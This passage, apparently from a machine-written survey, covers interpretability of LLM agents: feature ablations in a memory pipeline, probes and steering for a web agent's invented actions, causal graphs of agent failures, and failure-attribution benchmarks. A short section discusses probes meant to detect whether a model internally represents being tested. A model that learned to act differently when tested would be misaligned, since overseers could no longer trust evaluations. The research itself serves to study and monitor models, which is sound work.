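Only the 8B model captured more facts at every multiplier above one, with gains of 1.8 to 3.2 percentage points. Its accuracy on the questions rose from 57.4% to 59.8% at a multiplier of five but dropped to 56.2% at ten. Zeroing the features in the 8B model reduced the share of facts captured from 90.0% to 24.0%, which is good evidence that the pipeline depends on them at that size. Random features changed the results by less than a percentage point.

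The results in the other columns are strange. In the 4B model, multiplying the features by five ruins extraction, but multiplying them by ten slightly improves it. In the 14B model, deleting the features and multiplying them by ten both raise the result by more than four points. If the features simply carried a signal for extracting facts, these opposite changes should not have had the same effect. The researchers suggest that the 14B model spreads extraction over many other features, which could explain why deletion does no harm but doesn't explain the improvement.

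The results also don't match the single-token gaps. The gap for writing was largest at 4B (0.697), yet zeroing the features there lowered recall by only 4.4 points. At 8B, where the gap was 0.224, it lowered recall by 66 points. The pipeline experiment used a broader selection of features, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the token predicted in the writing test may have little effect on what ends up in the store. A model that becomes less likely to continue "User" with "owns" can save much the same fact by continuing with "has".

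### Diagnosing which operation failed

The study produced a method for finding which operation caused a wrong answer. The researchers collected 193 questions that the 8B pipeline got wrong, counting an answer as wrong if it shared few words with the correct one. They labelled a failure "write" if the needed fact never entered the store (76 cases), "manage" if a later operation overwrote or corrupted it (38), and "read" if it was in the store but the answer was wrong (79).

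For each failure, the method reconstructs the final reading prompt and runs the network on it. It then zeroes three banks of 30 features, one bank at a time. The banks are associated with writing, managing and reading. The method attributes the failure to the operation whose bank, when zeroed, most lowers the probability of the answer's first token. It needs no labelled examples and doesn't rerun the pipeline.

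| Label | Diagnosed "write" | Diagnosed "manage" | Diagnosed "read" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 59 | 8 | 9 |
| Manage | 3 | 29 | 6 |
| Read | 5 | 15 | 59 |

The circuit method's diagnosis matched the label in 147 of the 193 cases, or 76.2%. A DeepSeek model that read the pipeline's full log reached 73.1%, or 141 cases, six fewer than the circuit method. The standard error of the 76.2% is about three percentage points, as large as the difference between the two methods. A supervised probe on the network's activations reached 67.4%.

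The labels are uncertain by a similar amount. The writing and reading labels could come from the pipeline's records, but a language model judged the managing failures. That judge agreed with human annotators on 84% of a LongMemEval sample and on 79% to 82% for two other benchmarks. If it was wrong about 16% of the 38 managing failures, about six labels would be wrong, enough to erase the lead or double it. The evidence supports the claim that the circuit method does about as well as a model that reads the log, but not that it does better.

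One of the baselines also looks wrong. The study gives 51.0% as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, but that label, "read", accounts for 79 of the 193 cases, so the figure should be 40.9%. The correction doesn't affect the comparison with the log reader, but it does affect the researchers' claim that two simpler methods do no better than this guess. The uncertainty of the model's output (51.5%) and rules based on the answer's wording (45.4%) both do better than the corrected baseline.

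Accuracy is balanced across the labels, but a developer sees only the diagnosis, and some diagnoses are more reliable than others. A diagnosis of "write" is right in 59 of 67 cases (88%) and "read" in 59 of 74 (80%), but "manage" is right in only 29 of 52 (56%). The method is also less accurate at other model sizes, at 57.1% for 4B and 70.4% for 14B. It always names one of the operations, even when nothing went wrong, so someone must already know that the answer was wrong.

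The researchers tried using the diagnosis to choose among three repairs: amplifying the writing features and extracting the facts again, undoing the last managing decision, or amplifying the hub while answering. At 8B, this raised accuracy to 61.4%, compared with 59.8% for the best setting that amplified the features on every question, a difference of eight questions out of 500. At 4B, where the diagnosis is less reliable, choosing the repair this way did slightly worse than amplifying the features on every question.

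### When the search returns the wrong memories

The diagnostic examines only the last call, but the mistake may have happened in an earlier one. Earlier calls affect the last call only through its context, so the method has to infer what went wrong from the memories in the final prompt.

Suppose the user asks about her car, and the search returns five memories that don't mention it. At least three histories could have led to this:

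- The writing call never extracted the fact about the car.
- The managing call replaced it with the hiking preference.
- The fact is still in the store, but the search ranked five other memories above it.

If the five returned memories are the same in each history, the final prompt is also the same, so the method gives the same diagnosis, which can be right for at most one of the histories. The 76.2% accuracy suggests that real failures usually leave more evidence of their cause. For example, an overwritten fact may leave a related but incorrect entry, whereas a fact the model never extracted leaves no entry on the subject.

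When the search fails, the method cannot diagnose the failure correctly, because none of its feature banks corresponds to the search. The study's labels hide this problem, because any case in which the fact is in the store and the answer is wrong counts as a reading failure, even if the language model never received the fact. Amplifying the hub would be a poor remedy in such a case, because at best it would make the model rely more on the wrong memories.

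A developer can tell whether the network or the memory search caused a wrong answer without looking at any activations. She checks whether the needed fact was in the memory store and whether the search returned it. If it was stored but not returned, she adds it to the prompt by hand and reruns the final call. A correct answer shows that the network could use the fact and that the search had failed to supply it.

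Search failures may be common. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* tested every combination of three ways of writing memories and three ways of searching them on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% depending on the search method, but varied by only 3 to 8 points with the way of writing. Failures also occurred most often during search. Lewontin's objection applies here, because the size of these ranges depends on which methods the researchers chose to compare. Even so, storing raw pieces of the conversation did at least as well as mem0-style fact extraction, and it requires no language model calls for writing.

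## Web agents and the assumptions behind localisation

A memory store stays the same until the agent writes to it, but a web page can change after every click, and sometimes without one. This makes it harder to trace a web agent's behaviour to particular parts of a network. Aghzal, Geva, Stein and Yao tried to do this in 2026 with an agent that invents buttons and search boxes that aren't on the page, and concluded that agents violate the assumptions behind circuit research.

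### Three assumptions

Aghzal and colleagues find three assumptions behind successful studies of circuits:

- **Localisability:** a small set of components and context positions, all within one step, accounts for the behaviour.
- **Stationarity:** the inputs don't shift from step to step, so a researcher can compare each run with a fixed baseline that differs from it in one controlled respect.
- **Closed system:** nothing outside the model affects the outcome.

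The position paper *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* argues that agents violate all three assumptions. Aghzal and colleagues' case study, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, reports largely the same experiments but argues only against localisability and stationarity.

The Colosseum prompt satisfies every assumption. The landmark's name takes up a few tokens, replacing it leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and the prediction doesn't depend on events in the outside world. For a web agent, the choice of what to click may depend on the task, the page and the earlier actions together, and the context is different at every step. An agent can also make a bad decision and then carry out several steps correctly before the failure appears, so a researcher may analyse the wrong step. The same computation can also succeed on a website one day and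 fail the next because the owner has updated the site.

How much this matters depends on the behaviour to be explained. A model call depends only on its context and the weights, so a call that a researcher saves and reruns is as stationary and closed as the Colosseum prompt. She needs the page itself only to explain how the agent reached that context or what its action did afterwards. No choice of behaviour guarantees localisability, though, because the computation inside a single call may involve a few components or thousands, and researchers can find out only by experiment.

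### Surface-level and trajectory-level failures

The position paper also divides agent failures into two kinds. In a surface-level failure, the generated text itself is wrong, such as a malformed argument or a command with a syntax error. For example, a web agent might copy a valid action but drop a closing bracket. In a trajectory-level failure, the agent makes a wrong decision, though its text can be well formed. For example, a user asks for a footballer's World Cup statistics from espn.com, and the agent searches Google, clicks the player's name and ends up on Wikipedia. Other trajectory-level failures include gradually drifting from the goal and persisting with a plan despite evidence against it.

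Aghzal and colleagues think current methods can partly explain surface-level failures in agents but fall short on trajectory-level ones. They acknowledge that some failures lie in between, and their case study seems to be one. They class invented page elements as trajectory-level because the agent seems to have committed to a plan that the page doesn't allow. But an agent can make this mistake in its first action, in a single model call, and most of their measurements concern a single call. The results are therefore better evidence of how a model makes one decision in a complicated context than of how an error develops over a trajectory.

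### An agent that invents search boxes

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, and worked on live websites for up to ten steps per task. At each step, control code extracted a list of possible actions from the page. The prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, this list and up to three earlier steps. The model had to write a one-sentence thought and then an action from the list. Aghzal and colleagues counted an action as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list. In 300 episodes the agent produced 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them were hallucinated.

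In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. It tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the list didn't contain that box. It could have clicked the "Shop" link instead.

This definition compares the action with the list, not the live page. An action on a real search box would count as invented if the control code had failed to list the box, and so would a listed action copied with one character wrong. The 32.6% may therefore include some scaffold errors and some copying errors.

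Aghzal and colleagues used the logit lens to see how the invented actions formed. This method applies the network's output weights to an intermediate layer to show which token that layer ranks highest. In layers 21 to 27, the top-ranked tokens converged on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" in hallucinated cases, and on words from the page in valid cases. At layer 24 the top-ranked token was often the Chinese word for "search", which suggests that the network represented a general idea of searching before it selected an English word.

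### Predicting and steering the error

Aghzal and colleagues trained probes at the end of the prompt, at the start of the selector (the expression that identifies a page element) and at the start of the selector's value (the text inside it, such as "Search make, model, or keyword"). At the end of the prompt, before the model had generated anything, a probe at layer 18 predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80.

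They take this to mean that the model has already committed to the invented action. The probe could also be detecting situations where errors are likely, such as a task that calls for a search on a page with no search box. At the start of the selector, the probe worked well even at layer 0, where the network has done very little computation. By then the model had written its thought and chosen between clicking and typing, so the probe may have been reading those words.

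For steering, they converted the probe's weights $w$ into a direction that points towards valid actions:

$$\hat v = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each activation in the training data. They added $\alpha\hat v$ to the residual stream at several strengths $\alpha$, and separately changed the output of chosen components.

| Intervention | Position | Hallucinations fixed | Valid actions broken |
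|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, layer 17, $\alpha = 40$ | Start of selector | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Steering, layer 18, $\alpha = 20$ | End of prompt | 36.6% | 1.5% |
| Steering, layer 18, $\alpha = 20$ | Start of value | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Steering, layer 18, $\alpha = 10$ | Start of value | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| Best change to chosen components | Start of value | 8.9% | 2.4% |

At the error rate in this dataset, the best steering would fix about 28 of every 100 actions and break about 5. But the sample is small. All the steering percentages in the table fit whole numbers out of 41 hallucinated and 129 valid actions, so the headline result is apparently 35 fixes out of 41. An action counts as fixed if it appears on the list, though it may not help with the task. The case study does not compare the steering with a random direction of the same length, which was enough to trigger some tool calls in Gong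 and colleagues' experiments.

### Why the search for components found so little

Aghzal and colleagues first tested single components by multiplying the output of one MLP by ten or adding noise to one attention head. Most of these changes had little effect on the probability of a valid action, and the errors they did cause looked unnatural. Amplifying the MLP at layer 15 turned one valid value into "VAR-1" followed by a long row of zeros, whereas the values the agent invented without intervention looked like plausible labels. They infer that no single component contributes much to the error the agent makes without intervention.

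The amplification test can't support that conclusion, because it fails Craver and colleagues' matching condition. An MLP that produces gibberish when amplified tenfold could still contribute to hallucinations at its normal strength.

They then changed components in groups, testing more than 40 combinations. The best combination tripled the output of the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24, which gave the 8.9% in the table. Tripling the heads in layer 27 as well fixed fewer hallucinations (5.9%) and broke 27.6% of valid actions.

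The 85% and 8.9% results come from interventions at different positions, so the contrast between them is weaker evidence than it looks that the computation is spread across the network. Aghzal and colleagues changed the components at the start of the value, where steering never fixed more than 46.3%. When they steered there weakly enough to break only 4.6% of valid actions, they fixed 14.6%, apparently 6 cases of 41, which is too few to distinguish from 8.9%. By that point the model has already written the first part of the selector, so any intervention may come too late. Scaling a component also amplifies everything it writes, including information unrelated to the choice. It would be fairer to intervene on the same components at the start of the selector, where steering works best.

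Another set of experiments tested which part of the context affects the output by adding noise to the activations over each part. In cases where the model wrote "Search", the probability of that word was 0.672 with noise over the task description and 0.325 with noise over the action list. So the list affects whether the model writes "Search", an invented action that isn't on it. Some of the difference may be due to length, since an action list is probably much longer than a task description and noise there disturbs more of the context.

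Aghzal and colleagues then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the residual stream at layer 27 recovered 0.36 of the lost probability. But layer 27 is the last layer, so if they restored the position that predicts the word, the prediction would return whatever the mechanism was. Restoring a single layer's attention output or MLP is more informative. The attention outputs each recovered at most 0.075 and the MLPs at most 0.067, as we would expect if the mechanism is spread across many layers.

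The relevant part of the context also varied between examples. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same selector value earlier in the task. When noise covered the action list in those steps, the model took the value from its action history, which the control code includes in the prompt, and made the same choice. Noise changed its decision only when the list was the sole source of the value. An average over all valid steps would therefore understate how much the list matters. A researcher could avoid this by removing the history, or by separately analysing the steps in which the history contains the value.

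### Building a matched pair

Valid and hallucinated actions usually come from different tasks, pages and histories, so they rarely form the matched pairs that activation patching needs. Aghzal and colleagues tried to construct pairs by taking a valid first action, deleting it from the list and running the model again. They report that only 38% of these deletions led to a hallucination and that in the other 62% the model chose another valid action.

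The two runs then diverged quickly. At the next step, they chose the same action in only 28.1% of cases, and the similarity of their pages (the number of shared words divided by the number of words on either page) fell from 1 to 0.52. So activations from one run were no longer a sensible replacement for activations from the other.

This is a serious obstacle to patching across a trajectory, but a smaller one to explaining the first decision. In the successful 38%, the two prompts have the same task and page and differ by one list entry, the kind of pair that patching requires. Gong and colleagues found their tool-call vector using pairs selected in the same way. If about two thirds of the 300 first actions were valid, the deletions would give roughly 75 usable pairs. Deleting an entry shifts all the later tokens, so replacing it with an unrelated entry of the same length would be better.

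For later steps, a researcher could save the context at some step, generate many continuations with and without a particular action, and compare how often each group fails. Bogdan and colleagues did this with sentences. Doing it with web actions requires stored copies of the websites, so that both groups run on the same pages.

### When the prompt format changes

The steering direction came from prompts that listed the actions in JSON. Aghzal and colleagues tested it again on the same tasks with the actions in a numbered list. At $\alpha = 40$, steering fixed 58.1% of hallucinations, down from 85.4% with JSON, and still broke 7.0% of valid actions. The probes also became much less accurate. They conclude that the direction is entangled with the format of the actions.

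However, besides changing the look of the list, the new prompt told the model to answer in a different order. In the JSON format, the selector comes straight after the action type. In the list format, the model writes the visible text of the element it wants before the selector, so a model that is inventing a search box may have already named it by the time it starts the selector. Steering in the original format was also much weaker at a later position, so some of the 27-point drop may be due to timing.

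*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) isolates the effect of format more carefully. It studies probes meant to detect whether a model internally represents that it is being tested. Six ways of presenting a task as a test were combined with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, giving 36 pairs around identical task text. Probe directions derived from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, whereas directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

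Changing the wording could even reverse the relationship between probe score and model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Noël also calculated how reliably the scores would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability could not exceed 0.021 with a single pair of wordings, however many tasks he added, but it approached 0.541 as the number of wordings grew.

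*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) makes the same objection to probes for types of reasoning. In that study, the input format was enough to separate the supposed types perfectly.

Better training data can fix at least some of this. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), an ordinary probe misclassified 94.5% of everyday requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format. Training the probe on pairs in which format and purpose varied independently reduced the error to 7.2%, and the retrained probe also identified all the tests written in a casual style. Researchers could similarly train the web agent's probe on several list formats, then test it on a format left out of training. If steering then worked equally well in the new format, the present weakness would lie in the method used to find the direction, and the network might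 well represent the error independently of format.

### When a direction changes its meaning

Even with a fixed format, a direction may stop meaning the same thing as the context grows. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. If $\phi(q,a)$ is its score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin over a set of questions is

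$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. A negative margin means that the true answers now lie on the "false" side. The training data included prompts that told the model to give the opposite of every real answer, so that the classifier would not simply track which answer the model was supposed to give.

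Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model comes to describe itself as a god. The margin hardly changed for basic science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. When two characters argued for and against the model being conscious, the representation flipped back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories clearly labelled as fiction had much less effect. The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and small in the 4-billion one.

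It made little difference whether the tested model or another one had written the conversation, as we would expect if only text carries over between calls. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in the same conversation. They interpret the changes as role-play, but they tested few conversations and haven't identified the mechanism.

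For agents, this suggests that a probe trained on early steps may become unreliable later in a task. The web agent is poorly suited to testing for this effect, because its control code keeps only three earlier steps and stops after ten. Agents that keep their whole history are more likely to show it. An easy test would be to train a probe on the first few steps of long tasks and measure its accuracy on the last few.

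### Three claims about where the mechanism is

Although the search for components failed, the model must contain some mechanism for the error in a single decision, because the network alone computes the probability of "Search" from the context. Steering also changes the decision without changing the page or the prompt, so the network's state affects the decision.

A second claim, and the best reading of the evidence so far, is that the mechanism is in the model but spread over many components. Restoring any one layer recovered little, and no combination of components fixed many errors. The support is moderate because the interventions came late in the action and some were crude. As with the tool-call vector, one direction was enough to change most decisions, even if hundreds of components helped write it.

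The third claim is that the mechanism includes the page. As with the notes file, this is false if we are explaining the model's choice in a fixed context, but it can be true if we are explaining how a whole task fails. During a task, one action can affect the next through the page and the code that turns the page into a list. In the deletion experiment, for example, changing the first action usually led to a different page and a different second action.

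The case study offers no direct evidence against the closed-system assumption, because its measure of error makes the assumption true. The study checks whether an action is on the list, which depends only on the context and the generated text. If the site's owner removed a button just after the control code listed it, the agent would click the missing button and the task would stall, but the study would count the action as valid. To test the assumption, researchers would have to hold the context fixed, vary the live page, and measure whether the action works.

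### One small model and a few methods

Aghzal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on one type of task with a selection of methods. They expect the same difficulties in robots, coding agents and agents that call tools, and cite studies in which early mistakes spread through later steps. Those studies show similar behaviour, which can have different mechanisms. A larger model might handle invented elements with a neater circuit. It might also be harder to probe, since Lampinen and colleagues found the largest changes in the largest Gemma 3 model they tested.

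Better methods might also succeed where these failed. Aghzal and colleagues reply that careful use of existing tools gives only partial insight, because causal methods can't yet handle so many interacting variables. But some of their negative results come from choices that others could improve. They applied a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features at layer 27, and found that the ten features that best separated hallucinated from valid cases mostly promoted unrelated tokens. They chose this layer because restoring it had recovered the most probability, which is a weak reason for choosing the last layer. Steering worked best at layers 17 and 18, so those would be better places to look. The autoencoder had also learned its features from ordinary text, and Aghzal and colleagues recommend training new autoencoders on agent trajectories.

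A more sceptical reply is that developers can study an agent's behaviour instead of its activations. Aghzal and colleagues answer that behavioural tests may miss rare failures that a monitor inside the network could catch. Anthropic has since published evidence that supports the sceptics on a related task, predicting how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. AI agents with tools for reading activations did no better at this than agents that only read the transcript. The web agent's probe had a different task, warning of errors before they happened, and it did this fairly well without anyone knowing how the network produces them.

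## Tracing one failure through the whole system

To decide whether to retrain the model, rewrite the prompt or fix the code that lists the page's buttons, a developer has to trace a failure back through everything that could have caused it, changing one thing at a time. A probe that predicts invented search boxes doesn't help her make that choice. Part of the tracing is easy in an agent because the control code determines which parts feed into which, so she can draw most of the causal connections before running any experiments.

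### The causal graph of a trajectory

A causal graph has a node for every quantity that could have been different, and an arrow from each node to the nodes it directly affects. For model call $t$ of an agent, the following equations give the arrows:

$$c_t = B(q, m_t, Y_{<t}, r_{<t}) \qquad a_t = N(c_t, W) \qquad Y_t = G(a_t, u_t)$$

$$r_t = T(Y_t, e_t) \qquad m_{t+1} = S(m_t, Y_t)$$

The control code $B$ builds the context $c_t$ from the user's request $q$, the store's contents $m_t$, and the earlier outputs and tool results. The network $N$ computes the activations $a_t$ from the context and the weights $W$. The sampler $G$ turns the activations into the text $Y_t$, using random numbers $u_t$. A tool $T$ carries out any command in that text and returns a result $r_t$, which also depends on $e_t$, the state of the outside world. Other control code, $S$, updates the store.

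This graph shows each model call as a single step. A researcher can draw the call's forward passes separately when a failure begins mid-sentence. She can also give a rule in the control code its own node if she wants to change that rule.

| Node | Intervention | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Patch in activations from a matched run | Whether the network's state at that place affects the output |
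| Output | Resample it, or replace it with other text | Whether the output was likely or a rare draw, and what it caused later |
| Store | Edit or delete an entry before the code loads it | Whether the failure depends on what the agent saved |
| Tool result | Replace it with a different result | Whether the failure depends on what the tool returned |
| Control code | Change a rule and rerun | Whether the failure depends on how the code selects or presents information |
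| Weights | Run another model on the same context | Whether the failure depends on which network reads the context |

After any of these changes, the researcher has to rerun everything downstream and keep everything upstream as it was. Editing a note after the control code has loaded it can't affect the current call. Existing software already supports parts of this work. For example, *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' responses. Sampling makes every run slightly different, so the researcher has to compare failure rates over many reruns.

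### A hotel room on the wrong night

Suppose that in March a user tells her agent that a team dinner is on 12 June, and the agent saves a note. In April the organiser moves the dinner to 19 June and updates the shared calendar, but nobody updates the note. In May the user asks the agent to book a hotel room for the night of the dinner.

1. The control code searches the store and puts "Team dinner: 12 June" in the context. It leaves out the date on which the agent wrote the note.
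2. In the first model call, the model generates a request to the calendar tool.
3. The tool returns "Team dinner, 19 June".
4. In the second model call, the context contains both dates, and the model books a room for 12 June.

A developer saves the contexts and connects the agent to a copy of the booking site. After each change, the developer reruns the task 100 times from just before the second call, rebuilding the context where necessary. All the numbers are invented.

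| Change | Bookings for 12 June |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Stored note edited to 19 June | 1 |
| Code shows when the agent wrote each note | 9 |
| Another model, same context | 6 |
| Another model, and code shows when the agent wrote each note | 1 |
| Activations over the note's date patched in from the run with the edited note | 11 |

The unchanged runs show that the booking was not a chance result of sampling. Editing the note shows that the agent used it, but an agent that handled its notes perfectly would also respond to an edit. Patching shows that the note's influence passes through the activations at those tokens, as it would in any network that reads notes. Neither result shows which component is at fault, because that depends on what each component was supposed to do. Someone has to decide, for example, that the model should trust a calendar over an undated note, or that the code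 should supply dates.

With the original model and scaffold, the failure count is $Y_{11} = 92$. Showing the date of the note prevents most of these failures, and so does changing the model. The interaction between model and scaffold is $(92 - 9) - (6 - 1) = 78$, so most of the failures occur only when the scaffold hides the note's age and the model follows undated notes.

Other results would point elsewhere:

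| Repair the scaffold only | Repair the model only | Repair both | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Still fails | Fixed | The fault is in the scaffold |
| Still fails | Fixed | Fixed | The fault is in the model |
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | The failure needs both faults |
| Still fails | Still fails | Fixed | There are two faults, and each is sufficient |

The last row is the most likely to mislead a developer. Suppose the original system fails in 95 of 100 runs, and the control code also clips the calendar's reply just before the line about the dinner. If she restores that line but keeps the original model, it still follows the note in 92 runs. If she changes the model but leaves the clipping in place, the new model never receives the correct date and books 12 June in, say, 96 runs. Testing one change at a time, she would conclude that neither the clipping nor the model matters. Making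 both changes reduces the failures to 6, so the interaction is now $(95 - 92) - (96 - 6) = -87$. Backup attention heads hide each other's contributions in the same way.

These readings also depend on which repairs she tries. A very cautious model might notice the conflicting dates and ask the user, which would prevent the failure even if the original model had behaved reasonably. A successful repair therefore shows that a component could have prevented the failure, but not that it was at fault.

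If the model contributed to the failure, the developer can then look inside it. She needs two prompts that differ only in whether the note has a date, because the model follows the note in one and the calendar in the other. Patching between these prompts could show where the network selects between the note and the calendar.

### Causal abstraction across the boundary

The developer might summarize her results as a much simpler causal model, where the agent books the calendar's date if the context shows that the note is old, and the note's date otherwise. Causal abstraction is a standard for judging such summaries. A simple model is an abstraction of a detailed one if the two produce the same outputs under matched interventions.

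Let $L$ be the detailed model, with all the nodes above, and $H$ the simple one. A map $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and a second map $\omega$ matches each permitted intervention $i$ on $L$ with an intervention on $H$. The condition is that for every starting state $x$ and every permitted $i$,

$$\tau(L_i(x)) = H_{\omega(i)}(\tau(x))$$

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the real agent and then summarises the result, while on the right she summarises first and then makes the matching change in the simple model. For example, editing the note to 26 June should make both the agent and the simple model book 26 June.

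This test involves only the store and the final booking. To make a claim about the network, she adds a variable $p$ to the simple model for the source that the agent prefers, and proposes that certain activations correspond to it. She can test this with two runs:

- In the receiving run, the note has no date on it and gives 12 June, while the calendar gives 19 June.
- In the donor run, the note has a date on it and gives 5 July, while the calendar gives 26 July.

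She patches the proposed activations from the donor into the receiver. If they represent only a preference for the calendar, the agent should book 19 June, the calendar date in its own context. If it books 26 July, the activations also carried the date, and her simple model of them is wrong.

The definition applies equally to code and to neural networks, but it is harder to meet when a mechanism spans both. She can read off the map $\tau$ for a file, but for activations she has to find it by experiment. She should fix that map before the tests, because a flexible enough map could compute the right answer itself, as a powerful probe can. She can set a program variable to any valid value, but she should keep patched activations within the range of normal runs. Changing a rule in the control code replaces a function instead of setting a value, so her simple model needs a variable that selects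 which version of the rule is running. Because the system samples its outputs, her simple model can match it only in probabilities.

The same fact also takes several forms as it moves through the system. The date of the dinner is in a file, then in the context, then in activations, and finally in the booking command. A simple model of this process needs at least two variables, one for the stored date and one for the loaded date, rather than a single variable for "the date the agent remembers". This is because editing the file after the code has loaded it changes the stored date but not the booking.

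Aghzal and colleagues write in their position paper that current interpretability methods have no framework for causes that cross the boundary between model and environment. Causal abstraction provides a formal criterion for such cases. But it doesn't find the neural variables or make a live website repeatable, so most of the difficulty they describe remains.

### Finding the decisive step from a log

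Rerunning a trajectory takes a lot of compute, and sometimes a developer has only the log. In a separate line of research, called failure attribution, researchers try to identify the part of the system responsible for a failure from the log alone. Most of this work concerns multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles take turns on one task.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled these by discussion.

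They tested three ways of using GPT-4o as a judge. It either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. Averaged over all the settings, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. Guessing would give about 21% and 12%, so the judge was much better than chance at naming the agent but barely better at finding the step. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

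In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for the task. To get training data without human labels, they gave an analyser model each failed trajectory and the correct solution. The analyser proposed a corrected action for each step in turn, and the system continued from there. They labelled the earliest step whose correction led to success as the decisive one. They also corrupted random steps in successful trajectories and kept the runs that failed as a result. The two methods produced over 2,000 labelled failures.

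The table gives accuracy on Who&When, in per cent, when the judge doesn't have the correct answer to the task. About two thirds of the logs come from algorithm-generated systems, and the rest from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
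| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o, halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole log | 51.1 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 19.0 |
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.7 | 37.3 | 63.8 | 20.7 |

AgenTracer is clearly better than Claude at naming the agent responsible for the failure, but its advantage in finding the step where it occurred is negligible. The Magentic-One part has only 58 logs, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), and AgenTracer found the step in one more of them than Claude did (12 against 11). Claude was slightly better at finding the step on the generated systems.

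One case in *AgenTracer* closely resembles the hotel booking. A team of agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in a quarter, and wrongly answered "North". An 8-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to trace failures attributed the wrong answer to a coding error at step 6, while AgenTracer attributed it to step 2, where the web-browsing agent had retrieved a file with the wrong date. That mistake became apparent only from evidence at step 11.

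The training labels are less certain than the word "counterfactual" suggests. The published procedure tests each correction with a single rerun and has no control run that keeps the original action. If a system succeeds on a third of its attempts without any correction, some ineffective corrections will appear to work. The analyser also has the correct solution. It is told to fix the local error without giving the answer away, but a correction that leaks part of the answer could make the run succeed from almost any step. Both problems would bias the labels towards early steps, because the search stops at the first success.

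The two definitions of a decisive step also differ when a run has more than one fault. Suppose steps 3 and 8 each contain a fault that is enough to make the run fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that after a correction, all later actions are made correct too. Correcting step 3 therefore also repairs step 8, so only step 3 is decisive. In *AgenTracer*, the agents continue from the corrected step and may make the mistake at step 8 again. If they do, correcting either step alone doesn't prevent the failure, so no step is decisive and the failure is left out of the training data.

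A more basic limitation for locating mechanisms is that the possible answers are all agents and their actions. In the hotel example, the code that hid the note's age isn't an agent, so a judge choosing from these answers would have to blame the agent that made the booking, which in practice usually means blaming the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent is "sometimes the wrong causal unit" and recommends ruling out the evaluator and the environment before blaming an agent. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) widens the set of answers by injecting faults such as corrupted tool outputs, context overflow and misrouted messages into five systems, with a matching fault-free run for each input.

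A log may also omit what the judge needs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) distinguishes a fault's origin, its activation, the first visible deviation, later symptoms and the final result. In the hotel example, the fault originates in April, when the note goes out of date, and activates in May, when the code loads the note. A log that begins with the May request contains the activation but not the origin. *TelemetrySuffBench* cites an earlier benchmark in which complete traces, which included the agents' inputs as well as their outputs, produced gains of up to 76.5%.

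### What injected errors measure

Later benchmarks are much larger because their makers inject the errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed trajectories, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if it failed. This is better evidence of what caused a failure than an expert's reading of a log. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent trajectories because methods now get nearly all of them right.

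Those high scores may have little to do with tracing causes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a simple classifier that reads each step's reasoning without comparing it with other steps. It found the injected error in 95% to 100% of runs from the two agent systems that record their reasoning, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs from one of them. The injected text apparently differs from what the agent normally writes. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected and natural errors, a similar classifier tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the injected errors and worse on the natural ones.

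A method can also identify an error by its position, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports each method's gain over a baseline that uses only position. It also cites studies arguing that it often makes no sense to ask for a single responsible step. The hotel example supports this argument because the failure required faults in both the model and the scaffold.

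### Proposals for explaining the whole system

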